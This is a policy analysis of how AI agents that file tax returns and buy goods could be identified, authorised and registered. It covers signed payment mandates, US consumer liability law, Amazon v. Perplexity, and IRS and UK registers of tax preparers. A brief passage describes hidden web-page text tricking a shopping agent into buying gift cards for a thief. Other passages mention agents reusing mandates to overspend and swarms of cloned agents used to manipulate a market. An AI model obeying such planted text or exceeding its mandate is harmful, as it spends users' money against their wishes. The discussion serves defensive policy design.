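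The project may also be of limited help to a tax authority. It covers agents that businesses use internally and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The IRS would be receiving returns from agents it had neither chosen nor configured. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's writers, acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to handle, because the organisation they contact has little or no control over their identity and may mistake them for people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to tie an agent's login to its user, but this work is also at an early stage.

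A legislature does not have to wait for all of this, because public-key signatures, limited tokens and lists of revoked credentials already exist and are enough for one user, one operator and one receiving body. The law could specify what the identifier must make possible, such as finding the signatory and detecting alterations, and leave the choice of protocol to a regulation that is easier to update. The IRS could begin by recording a public key for each firm that holds an EFIN.

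### Stolen credentials

A thief who copies a bearer token can use it until it expires or the service revokes it. NIST warns that companies often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tying each token to a private key helps, unless the thief copies the private key too or takes control of the operator's computer.

Tokens should expire quickly, so that a thief has ten minutes to use a stolen one instead of the three months they could have if it lasted from mid-January to the April deadline. The operator can keep requesting short tokens under the designer's longer-lasting credential, so she does not have to approve each one. She does need an easy way to revoke that credential, and the IRS needs to check for revocation each time it receives a return.

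A dishonest operator facing a penalty could also claim that a thief had used its key to sign the faulty returns. A rule could hold operators responsible for everything signed with their key until they report it stolen, which would encourage them to guard it and to report thefts quickly. The receiving body would have to record when each return arrived, since a thief or an operator could put a false date in the return itself. Applying the same rule to users' keys would be harsh, because users have no security staff and may not discover a theft for months.

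### Copied and altered agents

Software is easy to copy, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee only one copy of an agent is running unless the agent's identity depends on a particular piece of hardware. This is a serious problem for a marketplace that gives each agent a reputation or a vote. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how one person could run a swarm of cloned agents to manipulate such a market.

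Copying an agent matters less for tax returns if the operator is the signatory, because the operator answers for every copy that signs with its key. A rival that copied the software without the key could not sign in the operator's name.

An operator could also register a well-tested agent and later replace its model with a cheaper one. Ramil and colleagues explain that the identifiers cloud systems give to running programs would not reveal this, because they identify the program but not the model inside it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends tying an agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking it before every critical operation. A changed model would then fail the check. But an operator that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the model's files, so it would need the developer's help to prove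 which model it used.

Ramil and colleagues would also compare the agent's behaviour with a record of how it normally behaves. This may be unreliable because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can respond differently to the same input. A behavioural check might detect a sudden decline in an agent's arithmetic, but it would be less likely to detect that the agent had become slightly more lenient about home-office deductions, which matters more to the IRS. A tax authority could get better evidence by sending each operator the same set of fictional taxpayers several times a year and checking the returns.

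### A valid signature on a false return

A valid signature doesn't make a tax return true. Even if the designer proves who she is, the operator guards its key, the agent stays within its authority and the IRS finds nothing wrong with the signature, the return could still falsely deduct her kitchen as an office.

A long list of successful checks could easily make an official more confident in a return than they should be. A tax authority that used the identifier to decide which returns to examine should treat a valid signature as a way to trace errors, not as a sign that there are none.

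NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests from an agent begin to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people one login request after another until they approve one. A credential based on such a click would pass every technical check, even if the user hadn't read the request. One alternative NIST mentions is for the user to approve a plan of the agent's actions in advance. For a tax return, one clear summary before filing would probably be better than 30 separate requests.

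### Keeping the identifier from tracking the user

An identifier that helps an investigator link 5,000 faulty returns could also help a company link everything one person does. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal the condition, the budget and the interview, whereas a record of websites visited would show only that the traveller looked at airlines.

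This conflicts with some of the proposals for auditing agents. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) aims to let people reconstruct the full chain from the user's intent to the agent's action. Such a record would be very useful in a dispute over who decided to deduct the rent, but it is also the kind that worries Flanagan, so it matters a great deal who keeps it and who can read it. For tax returns, the operator could keep the log, and the return would include only a reference number that means nothing to anyone else.

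Flanagan points out that identifying software as an agent need not identify its user, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. If an operator has 100,000 users, making its number public does little harm to their privacy because the number reveals only which service they use, but an operator's number effectively identifies the user if there is only one. The first stage of Estonia's plan allows one agent per individual, so it could have this problem if merchants were able to see the code.

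The privacy objection is weak for tax returns, because the tax authority already knows who the taxpayer is. It is much stronger for purchases and job applications. For these, a registrar could give each user a different pseudonymous number for every receiving body. A pharmacy and an airline could not tell from these numbers that they had the same customer, but each could still recognise and block someone who repeatedly abused its service. Only the registrar could connect a number to a person, and it would do so only for an authority with a legal right to ask. South and colleagues suggest a related protection, in which a user has separate credentials for work and personal life, so that a service can reject an agent that tries to use one in place of the other.

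Investigations would be slower under this system. Suppose a faulty shopping agent makes 5,000 wrong purchases from 50 merchants, and the registrar needs ten minutes to check and answer each request for a name. One employee would need 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks, to handle them all. A single legal order covering all 5,000 purchases would be faster but would also make it easier to unmask thousands of people at once.

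Speed matters most when somebody is trying to stop a fraud in progress, and they may not need a name to do that. A merchant could ask the registrar to suspend a pseudonym immediately, and the authority could find out later who was behind it. A rule should therefore make suspending an agent much easier than identifying its user, and give people a quick appeal if their agents are suspended by mistake.

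Users would also have to trust the registrar, which would hold a list that criminals, companies and governments might want. Dividing the list between two organisations, so that neither can identify anyone alone, would make abuse harder. However, every legitimate request would then need two approvals, and an investigation would stop if either organisation were closed or uncooperative. The registrar could also publish how many names it discloses each year and to whom, and notify the people concerned once the investigation is over.

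A pseudonym does not protect a user if other details in the submission identify them. An order for shoes usually includes a name, a delivery address and a card number, and two merchants that share those details can link a customer's orders without an agent's identifier. Pseudonyms are most valuable for activities that do not otherwise require a name, such as comparing insurance prices or looking for a flat. Many of these activities involve no filing, payment or application, so they should not require an identifier under a rule limited to those three acts.

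## Authorising and tracing payments made by agents

When an agent buys something, the bank already knows whose money it is spending. Banks check their customers' identities when they open accounts, and every card payment includes an account number, an amount and the merchant's details. If the freelance designer notices a strange charge, she can dispute it the next day, and her card issuer can often take the money back from the merchant. By contrast, two years might pass before anyone questions the rent on her tax return. The card networks also have private rules for dividing losses between banks and merchants, so most card disputes never reach a court.

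Banks therefore need less help than the IRS to find the user, but they lack evidence of what the user allowed. The issuer sees the same card number whether the designer, her agent or a thief typed it.

### One purchase, message by message

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply this evidence. It sets rules for the messages that agents, merchants and payment companies exchange. The most important messages are "mandates", which are delegation credentials for a purchase. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

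Suppose the designer wants a particular desk chair if the price falls below $100, and leaves an agent to watch for it while she is on holiday. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants. She approves this on a "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of an AI model, and confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check.
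2. Her approval creates two signed "open" mandates. They list her conditions, such as the chair, the $100 maximum and the card to use. They also contain the agent's public key, so that a different agent cannot use them.
3. The price drops to $95. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. A digital fingerprint of the checkout ties them to that chair and price.
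5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that supplies her card details. The provider checks the signatures and confirms that $95 is within her limit. It then releases a payment credential.
6. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the Checkout Mandates. The merchant checks that the fingerprint matches the checkout it created and that the chair meets her conditions.
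7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout, and the payment goes to the card issuer, possibly with a signal that an agent is involved. The issuer can approve it, decline it or ask her to confirm it in her banking app.
8. The merchant returns a Checkout Receipt to the agent. The processor returns a Payment Receipt to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network.

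If the designer were at her screen, she would approve the final basket and sign the closed mandates herself. A merchant can also bring her back to confirm if her request was vague, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

The $100 limit is in the Payment Mandate, which normally goes to the payment companies, not the merchant. This protects her, because a merchant that knew she would pay $100 would have less reason to offer the chair for $95. She may lose this protection at a large retailer that processes its own payments, since AP2 lets one company play several roles.

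In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what she allowed, what the merchant offered and what each company accepted. The merchant may hold the documents about the chair, and the payment companies may hold those about the money. But AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep them or how to resolve disputes. As with operators' tax records, a rule would need to set a retention period.

The evidence of the user's consent may also be weaker than it appears. The agent's operator can run the trusted surface, and a payment company can accept a signature because the operator is on a list of trusted providers, even if the user has no credential of her own. The operator would then be supplying the proof that she agreed, even though it has the most to lose if she did not.

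An agent could also try to use the same mandate more than once. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but its security model assumes that the agent may be an attacker. If nobody else enforced this rule, an agent could ignore it and buy a $95 chair from each of four shops, spending $380. The credential provider is well placed to prevent this because it sees each request for a payment credential.

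### How Visa and Mastercard identify agents

AP2 has no central register of agents. Visa and Mastercard, by contrast, approve the agents that use their schemes.

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under the protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature against a published key. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues "agentic tokens", which are substitute card numbers for agents to use.

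| | AP2 | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers the agent | no central register, but the user's mandate contains the agent's key | Visa | Mastercard |
| What the merchant learns | that the user allowed this purchase | that Visa approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or buying | that a registered agent is paying |

Visa's scheme lets a merchant distinguish an approved agent from a malicious bot earlier, while the agent is still looking at products. AP2 provides better evidence that the user wanted the chair. A merchant could use both. Mastercard was among the more than 60 firms that supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

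These schemes are still young. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where two working groups are to continue standardising it. The published specification is version 0.2 and does not yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. Visa announced in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases, which is a trial-sized number for a card network. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, but the numbers of enabled cards and supporting firms are poor measures of how many people buy through agents.

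### Who bears the loss

AP2 is designed to give the card networks evidence for deciding who is liable, but the decision remains with them and the law. In the United States, the user's legal protection depends mainly on whether the payment was "unauthorised".

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the account holder starts it without actual authority and the account holder receives no benefit. If a thief steals the designer's debit card and she tells her bank within two business days of discovering the theft, she loses at most $50. If she tells the bank later, she can lose up to $500, or more if she ignores her bank statement for over 60 days.

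These limits do not apply if she gave the card or access code to the person who made the transfer, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, this exception applies even when the person exceeds their authority. For example, if she lends her brother her debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, she bears the loss.

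The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. However, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority can exist even when the cardholder privately set a limit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate with permission to spend up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had also asked American Express in writing to keep the account below $1,000, but an Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit did not apply because he had voluntarily handed over the card.

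These rules do not clearly cover AI agents, because both statutes refer to a person other than the account holder or cardholder, and software is not a person. A court could decide that the designer made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. It could also decide that the operator made the payment, but the designer may then have authorised it by giving the operator her card details. Either way, she would struggle to recover the money from her bank.

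Her best argument is that a signed limit is different from a private instruction. A payment company that receives a mandate for $100 can hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority to spend $400. The letter in *Martin* shows that telling the issuer about a limit may not be enough, but American Express had not agreed to enforce the cardholder's limit, whereas a credential provider that uses AP2 has agreed to check the signed limit.

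The position is even less clear when someone tricks the agent. Hidden text on a web page might, for example, make it buy gift cards for a thief. Regulation E protects consumers when a thief obtains their card or access code by fraud, but this thief never had either. The bank could say that the designer had authorised the agent that made the payment. She could reply that the thief was controlling the agent, much as a burglar might use her computer. Her argument seems better, since the thief chose the purchase and she gained nothing from it, but a court might not agree. AP2's *Payment Mandate* can reduce the damage by letting a user restrict the amount, the card and the merchants. An agent allowed to pay only one furniture shop could not buy the gift cards elsewhere.

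If the agent buys a child's chair for $80, the payment is within its authority. Credit card holders can dispute a charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, but here the merchant sent what the agent ordered. The designer would have to rely on the merchant's returns policy or claim against the operator.

When a cardholder wins a dispute, the card network's rules determine whether the issuer or the merchant pays. The merchant usually pays for fraud in online purchases, unless the issuer verified the cardholder through an extra security check. Merchants therefore have a strong interest in whether the networks accept a signed mandate as equivalent to that check.

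### A $400 purchase against a $100 limit

Suppose the agent finds a $400 chair instead and tries to buy it. The result depends on where the designer set her $100 limit:

| Where the limit is | What happens | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| In a signed mandate that the credential provider checks | the provider refuses the payment | nobody |
| In a signed mandate that the provider fails to check | the payment goes through | unsettled, but the provider's failure is easy to prove |
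| Only in her chat with the agent | the payment goes through | probably the designer |
| In a mandate that says $1,000 by mistake | the payment goes through | probably the designer |

If she typed the limit into a chat and gave the agent her card number, the issuer would see an ordinary $400 charge. If a court treated the charge as unauthorised use of a credit card, she would lose at most $50. Otherwise, she would owe the full $400 and have to return the chair or pursue the operator, whose terms may disclaim responsibility.

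A user could sign a mistaken mandate because the agent drafts its conditions. She might ask for a chair under $100 and approve a limit of $1,000 without noticing the extra zero. A $400 purchase would then pass every check, and the mandate would be strong evidence against her. A rule should require the operator to keep her original instruction with the mandate, so that she can show where the error came from.

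The simplest legal reform would be to treat any payment outside a signed limit as unauthorised, even if the user gave the agent access to the account. The user's bank would refund the user first and could then recover the money from whichever company failed to enforce the limit. If the user set the limit only in a chat, the operator should repay the user, because the bank could not have seen it.

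The user should have to offer to return the goods. Otherwise, a $300 refund would leave her with a $400 chair for $100. If the merchant takes the chair back and refunds $400, the remaining loss may be only the cost of shipping.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A merchant cannot apply special checks to an agent that it mistakes for a customer. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop through the user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text a browser sends to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

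Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It objected that Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping and that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports. Perplexity replied that Congress had meant to prevent something more like breaking and entering. In its appeal brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), it warned that platforms could use criminal laws to block competing software that their users chose to install.

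On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note that the injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal.

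The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this means a person. It considered the assistant a tool, so it found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent.

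The Ninth Circuit's decision has limits. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warn that an operator whose own servers contacted Amazon might lose.

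The ruling therefore gives operators a reason to run agents through the user's browser. If a payment rule used the same test, an operator could avoid responsibility for buying a $400 chair by changing which computer sent the order, even though its software made the same choice. Drafters should assign responsibility based on who controls the agent's decisions.

The ruling may also expose users to lawsuits. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. They are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms, and they may not know that the terms restrict agents.

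Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and should be able to set the terms for agents' access (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that the servers did more than the court believed, that could weaken the factual basis of the August ruling. The dispute is now back before the district court, which has yet to decide whether Perplexity is liable.

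Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, the evening before. Muse could shop on Amazon for its users, and Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

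Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a shop can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, and it might do so for commercial reasons, such as wanting customers to see its own recommendations. A law that required agents to identify themselves and let merchants refuse them for any reason would reward operators that hid their agents. The law could instead let merchants block agents that are unsafe or break reasonable limits, but not agents that merely compete with the shop's own service.

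## Admitting signatories to a register and removing them

Visa and Mastercard decide which shopping agents may use their schemes. A government that gave identifiers to operators would likewise have to decide whether to vet applicants or admit everyone, whether to register firms or individuals, how often registrants must renew, who can look them up, and when officials can suspend them. The IRS made nearly opposite choices for its two numbers, the PTIN and the EFIN. The United Kingdom opened a third kind of register in May 2026.

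### The PTIN: easy to get and hard to lose

PTIN applicants have to say whether they are up to date with their own taxes, but the IRS does not refuse a PTIN to those who say no. By November 2018, more than 30,000 preparers had admitted on their applications that they were behind, according to TIGTA's *Tax Return Preparers With Delinquent Tax Returns, Tax Liabilities, and Preparer Penalties* (2020).

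TIGTA also searched the IRS's database and found 10,495 people who had prepared more than 2 million client returns in 2016, an average of 192 each, without filing their own return for that tax year. About a third had not filed for four years in a row. IRS managers pointed out that some busy preparers have staff or work for a wage, so their income may be lower than the number of returns suggests. Even so, by mid-2019 the IRS was examining only 50 of the 10,495 for tax year 2016, and its collection staff were pursuing another 516.

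The PTIN let auditors find these preparers, but the IRS did little about most of them.

Before *Loving*, the IRS checked the tax records of all preparers who applied for a PTIN. After the decision, it stopped checking those without credentials. Tax Notes explains that this left the responsible office checking only credentialed professionals and preparers who joined the voluntary Annual Filing Season Program, the two groups that present the least risk. According to Procedurally Taxing, the IRS also generally issued the number before doing the check, so that preparers could keep working in the meantime.

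The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reports that the IRS cannot revoke a tax preparer's identification number (PTIN) for misconduct except in very limited cases. It asks Congress to give the IRS that power, and also asks for minimum standards for preparers. For tax year 2023, preparers without credentials completed about 83% of the professionally prepared returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Those returns accounted for about 96% of the money that auditors adjusted. Adjustments per return were roughly five times as large for preparers without credentials as for those with them, although the IRS chooses which returns to audit and the two groups may have different clients.

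Some critics say compulsory courses would make preparers more competent but not more honest. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that preparers who have invested in training have more to lose if they get caught cheating. An operator with thousands of subscribers already has a lot to lose, provided the tax authority can take away its number. Without that power, the authority can use the number to trace faulty returns to the operator, but can't use it to prevent more of them.

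### The EFIN and the May 2026 audit

A firm that wants an EFIN must name the people who run it and those in charge of its electronic filing. Each person must be at least 18 and a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The IRS (2025) checks whether the firm and these people have filed and paid their own taxes and followed the e-filing rules. The people named must also give fingerprints for a criminal record check, unless they are lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents, bonded bank officials or officers of a publicly held corporation. Approval can take up to 45 days. Firms do not have to reapply each year, but the IRS continues to monitor them and may remove any that have filed nothing for two years.

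In May 2026, the inspector general reported on how well these checks work. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026) covers about 116,000 applications that the IRS accepted from January 2022 to March 2025. Press accounts disagree about one of its main figures. FedScoop describes 138 as the number of people in TIGTA's sample, while Glover (2026), in *IRS May Have OK'd Ineligible E-File Providers, TIGTA Says*, gives it as the number of ineligible people the IRS accepted. Both are using a real figure, because the number happens to appear twice in the audit:

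- **The sample.** TIGTA drew a random sample of 138 officials from accepted applications and found unresolved problems with 14 of them. Eight had not filed a return or dealt with a tax debt. Three had a criminal record that the IRS had not followed up, two had no fingerprints on file, and one had unverified citizenship. TIGTA estimates that about 9,700 officials have such problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,387 to 15,648.
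- **The citizenship records.** TIGTA separately found 181 applications from people whose records showed that they were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The IRS said 43 of them had provided documents proving they were eligible, which left 138. Since the records were wrong about the 43, some of the 138 may be eligible too.

About 6,300 other officials had an unknown citizenship status. TIGTA picked 15 of these cases and found that the IRS had not verified seven. It did not choose the cases at random, so they do not show how common the problem is.

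Many of the failures involved people who joined before the IRS introduced a check. The IRS began sending all fingerprints for continuous monitoring in October 2010, but did not require earlier participants to submit new fingerprints, even when they filed new applications. In January 2026, the IRS was processing more than 26,000 fingerprint cases for monitoring, and about 94,000 participants still had no fingerprint images. The IRS had also never run its citizenship check on people it had already approved.

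A register that adds a check should set a date by which existing members must pass it. Yearly renewal is an obvious date, but renewal achieves little if the registrar ignores members' answers, as with the PTIN.

TIGTA also found 67 IRS employees named as officials of firms that had filed about 3,900 returns while those employees worked for the IRS. The IRS forbids its employees to prepare returns for payment, but its system did not check whether applicants were employees. A registrar of AI agents would need a similar rule, since one of its employees with a stake in an operator could approve that operator or warn it about an inspection.

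The audit measured whether the IRS followed its own admission rules. It is good evidence that vetting in practice can differ from vetting on paper. It did not measure whether the people wrongly admitted filed worse returns, so it does not show how much fraud better vetting would prevent.

### Stolen and borrowed numbers

When a filing number is hard to get, people have a reason to steal or rent one. The IRS bans firms from selling, renting or sharing an EFIN, and anyone who buys a tax business must apply for a new one. A software company that sells its program to a reseller must make sure the reseller's customers file under their own EFINs. The same problem could arise with AI agents, because one operator might let dozens of other companies sell its agent under their own brands.

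In April 2026, the IRS (2026) reminded the companies that transmit returns to confirm that each EFIN is active and belongs to the firm using it. Companies that don't can lose the ability to transmit. The IRS has a public directory of e-filing firms, but firms can opt out, so a firm's absence does not prove that its EFIN is false. ETAAC, a committee that advises the IRS on electronic filing, recommends that the IRS check EFINs and PTINs in real time.

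An earlier audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) identified 328 electronic filing identification numbers (EFINs) used to file potentially fraudulent returns, but the IRS had not evaluated them consistently, according to Accounting Today's *Inspector general finds problems with electronic filing IDs*. The count does not separate use by thieves from use by dishonest owners, and the available figures do not show how often people misuse EFINs. The IRS took an average of 1,080 days, nearly three years, to deactivate another group of 399 EFINs.

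Signing with a private key would make theft harder but would not prevent renting, since a dishonest operator would willingly lend its key. A sudden change in volume might reveal renting. TIGTA's *Processes Do Not Always Ensure That Electronic Filing Identification Numbers Are Assigned* reports that firms used 278,580 EFINs to file almost 132 million accepted returns in 2016, an average of about 474 each. If a small operator that normally sent 500 returns suddenly sent 20,000, the tax authority would have good reason to contact the operator.

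### The United Kingdom's register of tax advisers

The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began requiring tax advisers to register on 18 May 2026, under that year's Finance Act. According to *MTAR10100*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, the duty applies to a business that is paid to help others with their tax affairs and interacts with HMRC for them. Filing a return, making a payment and sending an email all count as interaction. A property lawyer who files a client's stamp duty return must therefore register, even if the lawyer does no other tax work. A foreign firm with a single British client must also register.

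HMRC registers the business rather than its employees, but it also checks some of the people who run it. Under the conditions in HMRC's *MTAR20200*, neither the business nor these people may have overdue tax returns, unpaid tax without an agreement to pay it, or relevant unspent convictions for fraud or tax offences. Insolvency, a ban on serving as a company director, and certain penalties for tax avoidance schemes also rule them out. The business must show that an approved body supervises it for compliance with money-laundering rules.

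Registration is free and is not a mark of competence, according to HMRC's *Fact sheet* (2026). In that respect it resembles a PTIN.

The rules on software are the most relevant to AI agents. Under HMRC's *MTAR10300*, businesses that only provide tax, accounting or payroll software for clients to use do not have to register. They lose this exemption if they also do any work that requires registration. Sending a return through someone else's software still counts as interacting with HMRC, so an accountant cannot avoid registering by filing that way.

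An operator whose agent files tax returns for users may or may not have to register with HMRC. It files other people's returns for payment, but it could argue that it only provides software and that users file their own. HMRC's *MTAR10150* helps somewhat, although it deals with cases where several human advisers work together. HMRC considers on whose authority a business contacts it, how the business presents itself, and who manages the exchange. An operator that signs in to HMRC's systems under its own name and answers HMRC's queries would probably have to register. If the agent works through the user's own tax account, the operator has a better argument that it does not have to.

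The British register covers only businesses that deal with the tax authority, so the rule seems to exclude an agent like Perplexity's, which leaves the user to file. A country that wanted to cover such agents would need different wording.

It is too early to judge the results. HMRC's *Check if and when you need to register as a tax adviser* sets later starting dates for some groups, such as 18 November for firms that provide only payroll services, and gives everyone three months to apply. Financial services organisations do not have to start until 31 December, according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. HMRC will wait until April 2027 to ask firms that already had an account for details of the people it needs to check.

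The three registers compare as follows:

| | PTIN | EFIN | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | the individual preparer | the firm, with a separate number for each office that originates e-filed returns | the business |
| Main checks | identity | citizenship or residence, own taxes, criminal record | own taxes, fraud and tax convictions, insolvency, money-laundering supervision |
| After admission | yearly renewal | continuous monitoring | must continue to meet the conditions |
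| Removal for misconduct | only in very limited cases | suspension or expulsion | suspension for up to 12 months |

### Listing operators or individual agents

The register should have one entry for each operator, because running copies of an agent are too short-lived to list. Each entry would have a separate line for each of the operator's services, such as its tax agent and its shopping agent, showing whether that service had passed the relevant tests. The IRS already does something similar with tax software, giving each package an identification number and recording whether it has passed its tests.

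Firms that only develop software must pass these tests but not the character checks, while firms that only transmit returns must pass the character checks and tests of their connection. An operator that prepares and sends returns should face both character checks and tests, because a company's honesty doesn't determine how well its agent works.

The operator's entry should also name the people who control the operator. Otherwise, the owners of a suspended operator could set up another company and run the same agent under a new name. The IRS can extend a sanction to other firms that involve the same people, and can refuse a firm that employs someone it has expelled.

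Vetting should be lighter for operators that send few returns. A criminal record check that hardly burdens a large company could delay a two-person start-up past the filing season. The registrar could admit small operators after checking their identity, limit how many returns they can send, and raise the limit once they pass the remaining checks.

The public part of the register could show the operator's name, its services and whether it is suspended, so the designer could check a tax agent before uploading her bank statements. Receiving bodies would need the same information in a form their computers can check when a submission arrives. The officials' fingerprints and dates of birth should stay private.

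### Proving that a company controls an agent

Anybody could apply to register an agent that belongs to somebody else, perhaps to borrow its reputation. If something went wrong, a company could also deny that an agent was its own. The registrar therefore needs evidence of who controls each agent.

The registrar could test an applicant by sending it a random message to sign with the agent's private key. The applicant could then place a separate random code on the website where users reach the agent. The IRS already requires e-filing firms to register websites that collect taxpayers' information before the sites go live, and to report changes within three business days. Finally, the registrar could submit a fictional taxpayer's details through the public website and check that the return arrives with the right signature.

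These tests prove that the applicant has the key and runs the website, but not that it decides how the agent behaves. A company that sells another operator's agent under its own brand might pass all of them. The registrar should ask who can change the agent's instructions and tax rules, and who can switch it off. If these powers are split between two companies, the register should list both, and the law should specify which one signs.

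### Which changes need a new entry

The IRS requires a firm to submit a new application if it changes its legal structure and needs a new tax number. A firm that adds a new official must resubmit its existing application. Changes of address or telephone number must be reported within 30 days.

AI agents change often. If each release needed approval and approval took 45 days, an operator that discovered a faulty tax rule on 1 March could not correct it until 15 April, the usual filing deadline. Until then, it would have to stop filing or keep using a rule it knew was wrong.

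The register could instead divide changes like this:

| Change | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| New owner or legal entity | apply for a new entry |
| New kind of filing, such as business tax returns | pass new tests before it starts |
| New AI model | repeat the existing tests and report the results before release |
| Corrected tax rule | report it the same day and keep the test results |
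| New colours or wording on the website | nothing |

Some changes would be hard to classify. A new instruction to "look harder for deductions" is only a few words long, but it could affect more returns than a new model. The operator should therefore have to repeat the tests whenever a change could alter what the agent claims. Operators would sometimes misjudge this, so the registrar would also need to run its own unannounced tests.

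### How quickly removal should take effect

An IRS suspension normally takes effect 30 days after the letter announcing it, or after an unsuccessful appeal if that is later. In serious cases, such as fraud or identity theft, the IRS can suspend a firm immediately. It rejects every return that a firm submits under an inactive EFIN.

In Britain, HMRC's *MTAR30200* also gives advisers 30 days to respond before most suspensions take effect, or 60 days if the problem is their own overdue tax or returns. A suspended adviser cannot act for clients through any channel.

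Neither system would work well for an operator with millions of users. Suppose an operator sends 100,000 returns a day shortly before the deadline, and a fault affects 1% of them. During a 30-day notice period, the operator could send another 30,000 faulty returns. If the IRS suspended it immediately, 99,000 people a day with unaffected returns could not file through it. An official might therefore hesitate to suspend the operator at all.

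Blocking only the returns that might contain the fault would be better. If the fault involves home offices and 5% of returns claim one, the tax authority could hold 5,000 returns a day and accept the other 95,000. It could release the 5,000 once the operator had corrected and resubmitted them. This is only possible if the returns or their identifiers include enough detail to tell the two groups apart, which is another reason to include the agent's release number.

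The speed of removal should depend on the reason for it. The authority should block a stolen key within minutes and let the operator register a new one the same day. If the operator itself is committing fraud, the authority is justified in suspending it completely and immediately. An operator that has only failed to pay its own taxes can have 60 days before removal, because its users' returns may be accurate.

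HMRC's *MTAR30650* allows suspended advisers to ask for temporary relief while they challenge the decision. If the only problem is overdue tax or returns, HMRC must grant it. In other cases, the adviser must show that it would otherwise go out of business, and HMRC must consider factors such as whether the appeal could succeed. A start-up whose only product is an AI tax agent could easily show that suspension would ruin it, even if the agent was still making mistakes. A rule for AI agents should therefore also require an operator seeking relief to show that it has fixed or switched off whatever caused the suspension.

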